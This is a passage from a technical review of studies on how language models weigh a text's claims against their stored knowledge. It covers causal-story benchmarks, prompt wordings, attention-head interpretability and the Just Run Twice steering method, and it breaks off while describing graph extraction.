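On causal discovery, irrelevant details from the text cause more than half of the errors. On counterfactual questions, unfounded answers are the most common error. Li and colleagues describe this as a change from distraction to unfaithfulness. But for Gemini 3 Pro, irrelevant details cause more than twice as many errors at the top level as at the bottom, and unfounded answers increase even faster. For the smaller Gemini 3 Flash, errors from irrelevant details stay at about 5 percent of all questions, while unfounded answers rise from 3 to 17 percent.

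An unfounded answer looks like a failure of selective retrieval, in which the model adds general knowledge that the text doesn't support. Measurements inside smaller models, covered in a later section, also suggest that these models use the relevant evidence less at the higher levels. We can't tell from the answers alone where the added detail came from, since a model might choose an unfounded option just because it sounds like a likely outcome.

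Model size affects accuracy much more on these questions than on causal discovery. On the counterfactual questions, Qwen3-4B scored 43.3 percent and Qwen3-32B scored 61.1 percent. Chain of thought raised Llama 3.3 70B's score on counterfactual questions from 62.1 to 67.4 percent, but lowered GPT-4o's score on questions about interventions from 78.0 to 75.1 percent. A model that scores high on identifying stated causes may therefore still depart from the text when a question requires further reasoning.

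### Supplying up-to-date facts

In practice, people usually want a model to override its memory because that memory is out of date. The TRACK benchmark tests this with multi-step questions, such as where the spouse of the current UK prime minister was born. A model whose memory still has Rishi Sunak as prime minister will answer about the wrong spouse unless the prompt corrects it.

In *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) break each question into the facts it requires, about four or five on average. They ask the model about each fact ten times and count it as known if the model's most frequent answer is correct. Then they ask the full question twice, first without help (closed-book), then with the facts the model didn't know (open-book). The model has to combine the supplied facts with the ones it already knew, which directly tests override and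 selective retrieval. There are 500 questions each on Wikipedia facts, writing code with current versions of programming libraries, and mathematics.

The table shows the percentage of correct final answers without and with the missing facts:

| Model | Wikipedia facts | Code | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 32.6 → 34.0 | 29.3 → 27.1 | 40.4 → 40.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.8 → 91.6 | 39.7 → 40.6 | 85.0 → 87.0 |
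| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.8 → 93.7 | 48.0 → 49.2 | 94.0 → 98.7 |

The facts helped Qwen3 and GPT-4.1-mini a lot on the Wikipedia questions but did almost nothing for Llama, and they made little difference to any model's performance on code. Feng and colleagues emphasise that supplying correct facts can make performance worse. The evidence for this is weak for the simplest method, which adds the facts after the question. Its largest drop in correct answers, across all seven models and three subjects, was 2.2 percentage points, which is within the margin of error.

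The larger drops occur with more elaborate methods, or under a stricter score that also requires the model's written reasoning to include every necessary fact. When Qwen3-1.7B received the facts and reasoned at length about mathematics, its strict score fell from 48.3 to 7.1 percent, but its share of correct answers rose from 58.6 to 75.6 percent. Citing this result accurately therefore requires naming the score that fell. A model fails the strict score if it skips an obvious step or reaches the right answer by luck, for example because the spouses of the old and new office-holders were born in the same place.

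Too many facts did clearly lower some models' scores. Feng and colleagues also gave each model the missing facts from all 500 questions at once, only a few of which were relevant to any one question. On the Wikipedia questions, Qwen3-8B's strict score fell from 77.7 to 51.5 percent. When it reasoned at length, its score fell from 73.6 to 11.2 percent, about what it scored with no facts. GPT-4.1-mini stayed at 70.8 percent. The extra facts play the same role as the premise about New York, and they seem to interfere more with smaller models.

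Models sometimes accept the facts they need and still answer incorrectly. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini included all the necessary facts about the library in 77.0 percent of the coding problems, but it both included them and wrote a working program in only 40.6 percent of the problems. Missing one fact also often led to errors in later steps. Averaged over all models, roughly 8 to 15 percent of facts, depending on the subject, were the first missed in their chain, and another 8 to 32 percent were missed as a consequence.

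GPT-4.1-mini answered more than 90 percent of the Wikipedia questions correctly when the prompt supplied facts it didn't know, while in the tests by Yamin and colleagues, the much larger GPT-4o was right only about half the time when a premise contradicted its beliefs. Differences between the tests may explain the gap. TRACK counts a fact as unknown even if the model had no belief about it, so many of the supplied facts may not have contradicted anything. They were also true and believable, and for questions about recent events they may have covered most of the chain, leaving little for the model to recall. To test whether plausibility matters, a tester could ask where the prime minister's spouse was born after naming three different people as prime minister: the real one, a plausible rival and a famous footballer. The model would need to know all three spouses' birthplaces beforehand, so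 that only the plausibility of the premise changed.

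## Telling the model to ignore what it knows

The obvious remedy for a model that answers from memory is an instruction such as "Ignore outside knowledge and answer only from the story". The first version of the Carnegie Mellon paper claims that such instructions fail on causal stories, but there is little evidence for this. No one seems to have measured how the instruction affects accuracy on conflict stories, so most of what we know comes from related experiments.

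### The claim that instructions fail

In that first version, Yamin and colleagues wrote that GPT-4o rejected links in the synthetic stories even when explicitly instructed to ignore outside information and allow illogical relations. That would be a serious failure, because the model had found the links and the instructions allowed it to accept them.

The question prompts in the paper's appendix only tell the model to use the narrative as context or to answer according to it, and the chain-of-thought versions also request step-by-step reasoning. None of them mentions outside knowledge or tells the model to ignore it.

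The nearest match is in the prompt for writing the stories, which tells the model to keep the causal relations "even when the causal relations do not make sense". The model received this line only when writing stories, not when answering questions about them. Yamin and colleagues may have meant this line, or they may have used a fuller question prompt that they didn't print, since the appendix includes only some of the prompts. They state that the code released with the paper contains all the prompts, so that is the first place to look for the instruction before citing the remark. In the published version, they dropped the remark and kept the plain questions.

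GPT-4o's scores of 67 and 52 percent on the CauseNet conflict items therefore measure how often the model followed the story when the question referred to it but nothing in the prompt ruled out other knowledge. They don't show that an instruction failed. GPT-5 Thinking did much better on the synthetic conflict stories with the same kind of question, so a capable enough model may not need to be told to ignore what it knows.

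The story-writing prompt is weak evidence that instructions can work, since GPT-4o did write that lack of sleep heightened the woman's euphoria. But writing an odd causal link is easier than endorsing it, because the model only has to produce the link. Asking whether one event caused another may lead the model to judge it.

### How the wording of a false statement matters

In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) kept each false fact the same and varied how the user expressed it. They took 3,462 facts on topics such as capitals and authors, replaced each correct answer with a wrong one, and worded every false statement in 19 ways. They tested 18 open models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

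After each statement, they asked two yes/no questions. If the statement is that London is the capital of France, a model follows the context only if it answers "yes" about London and "no" about Paris. It follows memory only if it gives the opposite answers. They measured the context-following rate, C / (C + M), where C is the number of times the model followed the context and M is the number of times it followed memory. A model that answers "no" to both questions counts towards neither. A tendency to answer "no" therefore can't be mistaken for reliance on memory, as it could in the CauseNet test.

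They also elicited each model's beliefs by asking both questions without the statement, and dropped any fact that the model didn't get right both times. Two models knew less than a tenth of the facts, which left 16 for the analysis. Ten of the 19 wordings differed significantly from the rest. The examples here apply them to the belief about sleep:

| Wording | Example | Models followed it |
|---|---|---|
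| Speech to a child | Okay sweetie, so losing sleep makes people happy. | more |
| Command | Remember that losing sleep makes people happy. | more |
| Supposition | Suppose losing sleep makes people happy. | more |
| Appeal to authority | According to a medical handbook, losing sleep makes people happy. | more |
| Formal tone | Sleep deprivation produces an elevation of mood. | more |
| Emotional appeal | Just accept that losing sleep makes people happy! | more |
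| Weak claim | Losing sleep might make people happy. | less |
| Report of a belief | My brother believes losing sleep makes people happy. | less |
| Rhetorical question | Doesn't losing sleep make people happy? | less |
| Counterfactual | If coffee didn't keep people awake, losing sleep would make them happy. | less |

Du and colleagues ranked the wordings by how well each model followed them, averaged the ranks over the models, and compared the averages with those from 1,000 random shuffles. Their table shows testers which wordings rank higher, but not how much a change of wording affects the rate, which the paper shows only in plots. A wording could rank high in every model and still raise the rate by only a point or two.

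The wordings at the bottom also don't all make the same claim. Saying that London might be the capital of France leaves room for doubt, and a brother's belief can be wrong. The counterfactual doesn't imply that London is the capital. A model that keeps its own answer in these cases may have read the sentence correctly, so a low rate doesn't necessarily mean it failed to follow the text.

The results still offer some guidance for causal stories. Models followed suppositions more than most other wordings, so describing a story as hypothetical probably doesn't cause the errors. The results for weak claims suggest that hedges matter, which is another reason to check the stories for hedges. Adding emphasis may not help, since claims with strong words like "definitely" weren't among the ten.

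Commands did well, but they named the fact that the model should accept. "Ignore what you know" leaves the model to work out which of its beliefs conflicts with the story. A tester could write "Remember that in this story, lack of sleep made her happier", but that repeats the hardest link of the chain just before a question that depends on it. A higher score would then show only that the model can use a link when the tester points it out.

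### Instructions that do help

Jeripity Venkata's experiment, described earlier, comes closer to testing the instruction itself. The models followed the document far more often when told to use only the document than when told to use their own knowledge, so an instruction about which source to use can have a large effect. But the experiment compared two opposite instructions, so it doesn't show how much the first one changes the results compared with a prompt that has neither. The conflict also concerned a single sentence, whereas the job story requires the model to join two links.

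The 2023 paper on context-faithful prompting reported that its narrator wording, which attributes the statement to Bob and asks for his opinion, was among its most effective methods. This seems to contradict Du and colleagues, who found that models were less likely to follow a statement when the user attributed it to somebody's brother. The results probably differ because the questions did. Du and colleagues asked about the real capital of France, and the brother's opinion is weak evidence about that. When asked for Bob's opinion, the model can report it without accepting that Bob is right.

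If that is right, changing the question matters more than attributing the text to someone. For the job story, "Bob says that the lack of sleep heightened her euphoria. Did the job make her happier?" should help less than the same text with "According to Bob, did the job make her happier?" A tester can check this with four prompts, naming Bob in only the text, only the question, both or neither. The "According to Bob" question is weaker on longer chains, because Bob may have described two links without concluding that the first event caused the last, and a model might reasonably not attribute that conclusion to him.

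*CounterLogic* (2025), a benchmark of logical reasoning, tested 11 models and found that accuracy was lower on average when logic conflicted with the model's knowledge. The comparison varied the material, not the instruction, so it confirms the problem in a different task but doesn't show that instructions fail. The proposed remedy is relevant to instructions because it has the model consider the conflict before reasoning about the answer.

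For the job story, the prompt could first ask whether lack of sleep normally makes people happier and whether the story agrees, and then ask about the job. The model could then state any conflict between the story and what it knows separately from its final answer. "Ignore what you know" tells the model to suppress the belief without first identifying it. The extra step also makes the model write more before it answers, which could help by itself, so a fair comparison would include a prompt with an equally long step on a neutral task, such as listing the events in the story.

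### Why an instruction might fail

Some of the possible reasons concern the instruction, and others concern how the model handles any unusual text. Different reasons call for different wordings, and some have more evidence behind them than others.

**A model can't literally ignore all outside knowledge and still answer.** Without that knowledge, for example, a reader wouldn't know that euphoria is a kind of happiness. In *Beyond Math*, Jiang and Ferraro make the same point about stories in general, and they want memory to be "selectively constrained" rather than eliminated. They borrow a distinction from cognitive science between verbatim memory, which is exact recall, and gist memory, which keeps only the meaning.

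That distinction wouldn't be enough for the job story. The belief that stressful jobs make people unhappy is gist, but so is the knowledge that euphoria is happiness, and the model has to drop the first and keep the second. Technical methods have the same problem. According to *LLMs Struggle to Perform Counterfactual Reasoning with Parametric Knowledge*, existing methods either enforce the premise or balance it against stored facts, and none is designed to keep particular stored facts when the premise is counterfactual.

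An overly broad ban can't explain the CauseNet errors, because those prompts contained no ban. It also doesn't fit the reasoning that Yamin and colleagues quote, in which GPT-4o found the link and called it illogical. A model that applied a ban too broadly would be more likely to miss the connection between euphoria and happiness. It would make such mistakes on agreement items too, because both kinds of item depend on ordinary word meanings. If a ban lowers accuracy on agreement items, the tester has good reason to suspect that the model is taking it too literally.

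**The model has to follow the instruction at every step.** The instruction appears only once, but the model can fall back on what it knows at any link in a long chain. If the model accepts each link independently with probability s, it accepts all k links with probability s^k. With s = 0.95, it would succeed on 90 percent of two-link questions, 77 percent of five-link questions and 38 percent of questions that span the 19 links of a 20-event story.

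This explanation fits the fall in accuracy on longer conflict stories, but other results count against it as the main reason. When GPT-4o extracted graphs from the model-written CauseNet stories, it put 98.7 percent of the conflicting pairs in the right order, so it could usually handle the links when it didn't have to judge a pair. In the reasoning Yamin and colleagues describe for the synthetic stories, the model also found the link before going wrong. Both results suggest that the model makes a single error at the end, when it compares its conclusion with its prior knowledge.

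A tester can tell the two apart by asking about every link stated in the story as well as the indirect pair. If the model accepts "the job caused the lack of sleep" and "the lack of sleep made her happier" but denies that the job made her happier, it went wrong at the conclusion. A reminder next to the final question might then help more than one at the top of a long prompt. If the model denies one of the stated links, it went wrong earlier, and a reminder about the conclusion would come too late.

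**Training rewards true answers.** Developers want their models to correct a user who says that London is the capital of France. A model trained to do this might also correct a story. Du and colleagues found some support for this idea when they compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. In most comparisons, the base models followed the false statements at least as often. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose instruction-tuned version followed them 18.1 percent more than the base version.

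Du and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning has this effect because it makes models attend more to instructions and examples in the prompt. But the false statement is also in the prompt, so closer attention should, if anything, make models follow it more. Training to give true answers seems a better explanation, though the experiment doesn't isolate it from everything else that changes between the two versions.

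Model size may also matter. The larger Llama and Gemma models followed the statements less often than the smaller ones, and Du and colleagues speculate that models with more parameters store knowledge more firmly. The instruction-tuned Qwen3 models followed the statements at a high rate at every size, except when the statement was attributed to a source such as an authority or hearsay. So neither larger size nor instruction tuning reliably makes a model answer from memory.

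GPT-4o got about a third of the conflict items in model-written stories wrong, even though the CauseNet question calls the story hypothetical. If the only problem were a habit of correcting falsehoods, that label should prevent the errors, because an invented story contains no falsehood to correct. Either the habit extends to text that the prompt marks as invented, or the word "hypothetical" is too weak a signal. Running the same stories and question with the label "news report", "hypothetical narrative" or "fairy tale" would help to decide between these explanations.

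**The model may treat the odd link as a mistake.** People silently correct slips when they read. Someone who reads that a patient recovered because the doctor gave her the wrong medicine may assume the writer meant the right one. A model could do the same with the sentence about sleep and euphoria, and answer according to what the writer presumably meant.

The evidence for this is indirect. GPT-4o objected that the link wasn't logical, but did not deny that the story contained it. In Luo and colleagues' tests, models almost always pointed out the conflict when a document was very implausible. *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* suggests that models judge a story's coherence more by what is typical in the world than by what the story has established. Such a model would notice that the link between lost sleep and happiness is unusual, but might miss that the rest of the story depends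 on it.

All of this would also fit a model that is simply biased toward true answers. Adding evidence that the writer meant the odd link could distinguish the two explanations. It should help a model that treats the link as a likely mistake, but do little for one biased toward true answers, since the link would be no truer of people in general. The job story already has some of this evidence, because the sentence about euphoria begins with "Surprisingly". A tester could add more by having a colleague remark that most people are miserable without sleep, and having the woman reply that she isn't. This exchange also repeats the link, so the control story should repeat it without the remark about other people.

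The last two reasons seem most likely for GPT-4o, because they explain why it could find a link and still reject it. The breadth of the ban and the number of steps may matter more in other models, or in questions that require a fact from outside the text.

### Four wordings for the job story

Someone writing a prompt can make the request clearer, though they can't change the model's training. Here are four ways to tell a model to answer from the job story. The third adapts the opening of the questions in *CLadder* (2023), where the model is told to imagine "a self-contained, hypothetical world" without any unmentioned factors or causal relationships.

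| Wording | What it makes clear | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "According to the story, did the stressful job lead to increased happiness?" | The question is about this woman. | Whether to accept a link that seems impossible, and whether indirect causes count |
| "Ignore everything you know about the world." | Memory shouldn't decide the answer. | How to recognise that euphoria is happiness |
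| "Imagine a self-contained world with no causes except those in the story." | Stress has no other effects on her mood. | Whether the model may fill in a step that the story omits |
| "Accept every causal link in the story, even if it wouldn't hold in real life. Use general knowledge only to understand the words and fill gaps." | Which beliefs have to give way | What counts as a gap, and whether indirect causes count |

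The first wording is close to the CauseNet question, which adds that the effect may be indirect. It also allows a model to bring in causal routes from outside the story. The story gives one route from the job to happiness, through lost sleep, but a model may have learned another, in which stress makes people unhappy, and could answer that the two cancel out. The story describes her as unusually cheerful at work, which should rule out that answer, but other stories may be less explicit.

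The third wording removes the second route because the story doesn't mention that route. This wording suits CLadder, where the question lists all the causal relations the model needs, but ordinary stories leave some out. In the earlier question about Timmy, for instance, the model has to supply the link from vegetables to health. A model that took the second or third wording literally couldn't do this, so "no" would be a defensible answer.

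The fourth wording allows that inference and includes an instruction for links that look like mistakes. It is longer, and it depends on the model recognising which facts the story leaves out. A model could count the effect of stress on mood as one of them. For chains, the wording also needs a sentence stating that a cause of a cause counts as a cause. Otherwise, a wrong answer may reflect a different view of causation.

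The fourth wording looks the most promising, but no experiment on causal stories appears to have compared these four. A tester could compare them by running all four on the same items, with the first as the baseline. An instruction to accept every link could make a model answer "yes" more readily without making it follow the story more closely, so the test also needs items where the story denies a familiar link, such as the version with the rooster. Questions like the one about Timmy would show whether a wording has made the model too literal.

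A tester can report the benefit of an instruction as the share of the gap between agreement and conflict accuracy that it closes. If g is the accuracy on agreement items with the baseline wording, c₀ the accuracy on conflict items with that wording and c₁ the accuracy on the same conflict items with the new wording, the share is (c₁ − c₀) / (g − c₀). For GPT-4o on model-written CauseNet stories, g is 99.8 percent and c₀ is 67.2 percent, so an instruction that raised conflict accuracy to 80 percent would close 39 percent of the gap. The tester should also measure agreement accuracy under the new wording, since a fall there would offset some of the gain.

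Small tests can easily miss such effects or show ones that aren't real. With 200 conflict items in each condition, a rise from 67 to 77 percent has a margin of error of about plus or minus 9 points if the two conditions use different items. If they use the same items, and the instruction corrects 30 answers but makes 10 right answers wrong, the gain is still 10 points but the margin is about 6. Both margins assume that the items are independent. Questions about the same story usually aren't, so the real margins are wider, and 20 questions about each of ten stories would be much weaker evidence than one question about each of 200.

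## What happens inside the model when story and memory disagree

An instruction can change how often a model follows a story, but the answers alone don't show what changed inside the model. Researchers who have a model's weights can measure how each part of the network affects the score of each possible answer. They have mostly used questions with one-word answers, such as the capital of a country, because a single word is easy to trace.

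### How two answers reach the same position

A language model keeps a list of numbers for every token in the prompt, and each layer adds to the numbers in those lists. After the final layer, the model converts the last token's list into a score for every token in its vocabulary, turns the scores into probabilities and, in most tests, answers with the most probable token.

In each layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and then a feed-forward block processes each position separately. If x is the list of numbers at one position, the layer replaces it with x + a + m, where a is what the heads add and m is what the block adds. Because these contributions are added together, researchers can convert a single head's contribution into scores that show which answer it makes more likely. The conversion is only approximate, particularly in early layers.

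Suppose the prompt claims that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. A head working at the last position does three things:

1. It gives each token in the prompt a weight, and the weights add up to 1.
2. It transforms the list at each token, multiplies the result by the token's weight, and adds everything together.
3. It adds the total to the list at the last position.

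If most of the weight falls on "London" and the transformation preserves the word, the head raises the score of "London", which is how a model copies from a text.

"Warsaw" isn't in the prompt, so the model has to supply it. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) summarises earlier work on how this happens. Early feed-forward blocks add learned facts about Poland to the list at the word "Poland", and later heads carry the relevant fact to the last position. Some heads can also look up the fact themselves. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) identifies such a head in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, that produces some capitals when given only the country's name.

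Both answers therefore gain points at the same position, and the one with the higher score wins.

### Why an instruction can have an effect and still fail

The scores in this example are invented:

| Source of the points | "London" | "Warsaw" |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that copy from the prompt | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| Heads and blocks that recall the capital | 0.5 | 6.0 |
| Everything else | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 5.5 | 7.0 |

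The model would answer "Warsaw". If these are the only two possible answers, the probability of "London" is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or 18 percent. Suppose an instruction to answer from the text raises the contribution of copying from 4.0 to 5.0. The probability of "London" rises to 38 percent, but "Warsaw" still has the higher score, so the answer does not change.

Accuracy on this item wouldn't change. If "Warsaw" had led by only 0.8 points, the same instruction would have reversed the answer. An instruction can therefore seem to work on weak beliefs and fail on firm ones, even though it shifts the model's preference by the same amount in both cases. Testers who can see the probabilities of "yes" and "no" should compare them with and without the instruction, because the comparison can reveal an effect that accuracy misses.

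In a real model, an instruction would change many contributions at once. Later layers would also respond to what earlier layers added, and these responses matter a great deal.

### Memory heads and context heads

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, used the Poland question. They made about 63,000 false statements by pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals, and tested GPT-2 and Pythia, a family of small open models. Models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training text. They also gave it more often when the false capital was common, so they were less likely to repeat "Beijing" than "Palikir" as a country's false capital.

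For each attention head, the researchers calculated the difference between its contributions to the two answers' scores. In a Pythia model with 384 heads, they picked out a "memory head" that favoured the true capital and an "in-context head" that favoured the false one. The unmodified model gave the false capital 26 percent of the time and the true one 43 percent. When the researchers multiplied the memory head's output by −0.7, the model gave the false capital 86 percent of the time and the true one 4 percent.

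This large effect from one head doesn't show how much the head normally contributes, because the negative multiplier made it work against the true capital. Strengthening the head raised the share of true capitals only to 50 percent. The head also promoted geographical words in general. When Yu and colleagues made the same adjustment on a dataset covering other kinds of facts, the model gave fewer answers from either source and more invalid ones.

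Ortu and colleagues found that a model can also answer from memory by suppressing the text's answer. Their prompts had the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 small continued with the false answer 96 percent of the time. Two attention heads reduced this tendency. Both put most of their attention weight on "Google" and lowered its score, but did little to raise the score of "Apple". Multiplying their attention to "Google" by five increased true answers from 4 to 50 percent.

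These findings held up only in part. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) reproduced the main results on GPT-2 and Pythia. But they found that, without the false sentence, GPT-2 gave the true answer for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. For the rest, there may have been no memory to override. They rebuilt the dataset with a proper check for this and still found the effect. But in the newer Llama 3.1 8B, adjusting the most influential heads raised the share of true answers only from 15 to 22 percent.

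They also replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as which company developed the iPhone. GPT-2 then gave the true answer about half the time, compared with 5 percent before, without any change to its heads. The two sets of prompts weren't identical, but the gap suggests that much of the copying came from the repetition. Adjusting the two heads on these questions cut false answers from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. More than 1,300 answers were now neither, so suppressing copying from the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will answer from memory.

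The most recent test, *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026), covers 31 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. It tracked the scores of both capitals through the layers and found that they separated clearly only in the second half of the network. Larger models generally relied more on memory, but the wording of the question could matter more than any property of the model. Qwen3-14B never preferred the true capital when the prompt used a question-and-answer format, but preferred it 95 percent of the time when the prompt ended with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" or the equivalent for another country. "Of course" suggests common knowledge, so it may change the request and make the true capital a sensible answer. Even so, a head that seems to favour memory under one wording may not do so under another.

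### Heads that serve both sources

Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested whether heads keep their roles when the conflict changes. They used two versions of each false claim. One was a single sentence, and the other was a fluent paragraph that repeated and embellished the claim. In Gemma-2b, a small Google model, they found the four heads whose removal most increased the probability of the false capital in the one-sentence version. By the earlier definition, these were memory heads. Then they removed the same heads in the paragraph version:

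| Head (layer, number) | Change in probability of the false capital: one sentence | Change: paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

When the paragraph was included, removing two of the four made the false capital less likely, so those two had switched to supporting the text's answer.

Li, Chen and Tong conclude that influential heads contribute to both sources at once, and they show mathematically how one head could do so. In their simplified model, a head divides its attention between the answer in the text and the subject of the question in proportion to e^C₁ and e^C₂. It copies the text's answer with strength C₃ and recalls the fact about the subject with strength C₄. Memory wins when

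e^C₂ × C₄ > e^C₁ × C₃

They prove that ordinary training on copying and recall can produce such a head, though the proof covers only a network much smaller than any real language model. The formula also suggests why repetition has a strong effect, since each extra mention of the false answer could receive its own share of attention. Fouilhé and colleagues found that stating the false capital twice made every Pythia model they tested prefer it in 85 to 97 percent of cases.

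Heads also depend on one another. Li, Chen and Tong ranked heads by how much removing each one raised the probability of the true capital in the paragraph version. Removing the top head raised that probability from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14. Changing an early head alters the input to later heads, which may then behave differently.

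### Running the model twice

Their method, Just Run Twice, is meant to avoid both problems. To choose the heads, the researchers take four example questions, each in three versions: one with no false claim, one with a false sentence and one with a false paragraph. They strengthen or weaken each head in turn and keep only those where the change helps in all three versions. They then select the best five, or the best ten in larger models.

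The model then processes every new prompt twice. During the first run, which is unmodified, the program saves the output of each selected head. During the second, the program adds a multiple of each saved output to the same head's output, positive for some heads and negative for others. Because the saved outputs come from the unmodified run, changes to earlier heads don't affect the adjustments made to later ones.

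The researchers first used the method to make models ignore false text. These are Gemma-2b's average scores over six kinds of fact, where the true answer counts as correct:

| Method | No false claim | False sentence | False paragraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1% | 11.3% | 0.2% |
| Instruction to rely on memory | 78.1% | 29.6% | 10.5% |
| Adjusting heads in a single run | 76.7% | 59.4% | 52.7% |
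| Running twice | 79.1% | 75.3% | 73.4% |

With two runs, the false paragraph lowered the model's score by only about six points. The researchers had chosen the heads using only capital cities, but the method also worked on athletes, authors and companies, unlike the earlier single-head adjustment.

A person testing causal stories wants a model that follows the text rather than its memory. Li, Chen and Tong tested this on five datasets with six models. Telling the model to ignore its internal memory changed average accuracy by between −3 and +5 points, while running it twice raised accuracy by 4 to 32 points. All six were base models without instruction training, so the comparison is unfair to instructions and is weak evidence of how a current chat model would respond to the same request.

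The gains also varied widely between tasks. Some of the biggest came on altered proverbs, where the model has to end a phrase such as "Better late than" with an unexpected word, but the researchers had also used proverbs to choose the heads. On passages with swapped names, which are closer to reading a story, the gains ranged from 3 to 25 points, and even with these gains only one model answered more than half of the questions correctly.

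The method also requires access to the model's weights, and someone has to choose whether to favour the text or the model's memory. It pushes the whole answer towards the chosen source, which could be a problem for questions that need both. Li, Chen and Tong acknowledge that they didn't study contexts that are only partly relevant. Strengthening the text's influence might help with the earlier question about Paris in Italy but hurt the one about New York.

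### How evidence reaches the answer on causal questions

METER, the benchmark that asks about stated causes, interventions and counterfactuals, comes closer to causal stories. Li and colleagues marked the passages containing the necessary evidence in 500 of its texts and measured how strongly those passages influenced the option that the model chose. They used a saliency score. For an attention weight A, the score is

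|A × ∂L/∂A|

where L is the model's error and ∂L/∂A is how quickly that error would change if the weight changed slightly. A connection scores high if the model is using it and the output is sensitive to it. The researchers added the scores over the heads in each layer and averaged them over pairs of tokens and then over layers. For Qwen3-4B, the results were as follows, with correct answers before the slash and wrong ones after it:

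| Influence on the chosen option | Stated causes | Interventions | Counterfactuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 0.169 / 0.125 | 0.114 / 0.094 | 0.110 / 0.099 |
| Other parts of the text | 0.095 / 0.126 | 0.086 / 0.086 | 0.081 / 0.088 |
| Question | 0.251 / 0.216 | 0.266 / 0.238 | 0.267 / 0.228 |

On the two harder kinds of question, the evidence had about a third less influence even when the model was right. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern. When the model got a stated cause wrong, the evidence had less influence than usual and irrelevant text had more, which fits the distraction errors described earlier.

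Li and colleagues suggest that models answer the harder questions from internal knowledge instead of the story. A saliency score can't establish that, because it covers only attention between parts of the prompt and doesn't measure what the feed-forward blocks add from memory. The score is also an absolute value, so it is the same whether the evidence supports an option or counts against it.

The wording of the answer options may explain some of the drop. For stated causes, the correct option largely repeats an event from the text, so attention can link matching words, but for interventions and counterfactuals it describes something the text doesn't contain. A model could use the evidence just as much for these questions and still have weaker direct links between the evidence and the option.

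The researchers also blocked attention from the options to the evidence in the first 24 layers. Accuracy fell from 83 to 58 percent on stated causes but hardly changed on the harder questions. This result is more informative than the scores because it shows what happens when the connection is missing. But the question comes after the text in the prompt, so the model can still gather evidence while processing the question and pass it to the options. Deleting the evidence from the text would remove that route too. If accuracy on counterfactual questions still didn't fall, the model would be answering them without the evidence.

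Instead, Li and colleagues repeated the evidence in the prompt. The results table shows accuracy gains of 0.4 to 2.6 points, although the paper's main text cites gains of up to 4.6. Models also chose more options that reversed cause and effect. Qwen3-4B made 35 such errors on intervention questions, up from 22. Evidently, drawing a model's attention to the right events doesn't ensure that it keeps track of which caused which.

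### How models represent implausible events

If GPT-4o rejects links in a story because they seem illogical, something in the model has to register that they are odd. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such a signal using four categories of event:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Probable | chilling a drink with ice |
| Improbable | chilling a drink with snow |
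| Impossible | chilling a drink with fire |
| Inconceivable | chilling a drink with yesterday |

The researchers took pairs of sentences that differed in category, such as one describing a probable event and one describing an impossible event. For each pair, they subtracted the model's internal list of numbers for one sentence from its list for the other, then averaged the differences across pairs. The average is a direction that represents the contrast between the two categories. To classify a new pair, they checked which sentence's list lay further along that direction.

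In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions separated the categories at least as well as the probability the model gave each sentence, and sometimes much better. They also came closer to human judgement. Almost everyone says a person could stay awake for 5 hours, about half say 5 days, and very few say 5 years. For these durations, estimates based on the directions in a Gemma model fell from 94 to 67 to 25 percent, while those based on sentence probability stayed near 60 percent.

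Models can therefore represent how plausible an event is, not only how likely its wording is. Lepori and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that changing these directions affects what a model writes. They also studied single events, whereas the job story links two ordinary events, losing sleep and feeling cheerful, and only the claim that one led to the other is unusual. That link is improbable but not impossible, and the contrast between improbable and impossible events was the last to emerge as models got larger and trained for longer.

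A tester could use an open model to measure where each causal link in a set of stories falls along the model's internal direction from probable to improbable. If the model made more errors on links it represented as less plausible, even when comparing cases with equally strong prior beliefs, that would support the idea that it rejects implausible links as mistakes.

### From capitals to causal stories

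No study described here traces a conflict between memory and a causal chain, so applying this work to the job story is an inference. A head can copy "London" because the word is in the prompt, but the job story contains no "yes" to copy. The "no" from memory is also a judgement about stressful jobs, which the model may not store the way it stores a capital. The job story may involve different heads, or the work may be spread over so many that no small group matters, as seems to be the case in Llama 3.1 8B.

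The models are also smaller than the ones people mostly use, and outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o. But Llama 3.1 8B has open weights and shows the problem too. A researcher could give it the happier and the miserable versions of the job story and compare the scores for "yes" and "no" after each layer.

If the scores never differed between the two versions, the story's claim about sleep would not be affecting the answer. If the score for "yes" rose in the happier version and then fell in later layers, the model would have used the link before something overrode it. The researcher could then replace the outputs of individual attention heads in one version with their outputs in the other to find which heads change the answer.

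## Getting the model to answer from the text

The options for correcting these errors depend on how much of the system someone controls. Anyone can change a prompt. Changing how a model picks each word requires access to the probabilities it gives to possible next words, and adjusting or retraining the model requires access to its weights. The largest measured gain on causal stories comes from a prompt change called graph extraction, though it's less clear why it works.

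### Extracting the graph

For the job story, graph extraction takes four steps:

1. List the events in random order: increased happiness, stressful job, improved cognitive function, lack of sleep.
2. Give the model the story and the list, and ask for a single causal chain that contains every event. Leave out the yes/no question.
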